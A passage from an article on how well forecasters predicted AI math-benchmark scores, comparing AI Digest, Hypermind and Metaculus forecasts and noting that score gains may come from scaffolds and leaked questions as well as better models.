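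Even so, 14% of 15 problems is only about two, so the experts' forecast allowed for little improvement in 2026. The top quarter of superforecasters were less cautious, predicting at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use such questions to find the most accurate forecasters and compare their views on other topics.

### What the better 2025 forecasts show

The AI Digest respondents had an advantage over Hypermind's 2021 forecasters because they had seen Minerva, GPT-4 and, in many cases, o3, and could extend a trend that had barely begun when the earlier contest started. Some may simply have learned that scores rise quickly. Forecasters' wider views of AI are still changing too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact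 over the previous nine months.

A one-year forecast is also easier than a three-year one. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic about MATH for June 2023, but its median for June 2025 was 88%, which models passed before the end of 2024. A short horizon can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hypermind's worst miss was on a forecast made less than a year ahead.

The respondents were also different people, and most of them expected faster AI progress than the public or many experts did, which should have made large underestimates less likely. But the respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

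Even accurate forecasts don't show why scores rose. Suppose a benchmark record rises by 20 points a year, 12 from better models and 8 from better scaffolds and leaked questions. A forecaster who extends the trend will predict next year's score correctly as long as both gains continue, without knowing how large either one is. The forecast will be too high if developers run out of easy improvements to their scaffolds, or if someone replaces the leaked questions. The forecaster would then seem to have overestimated the models, although they had improved as much as before.
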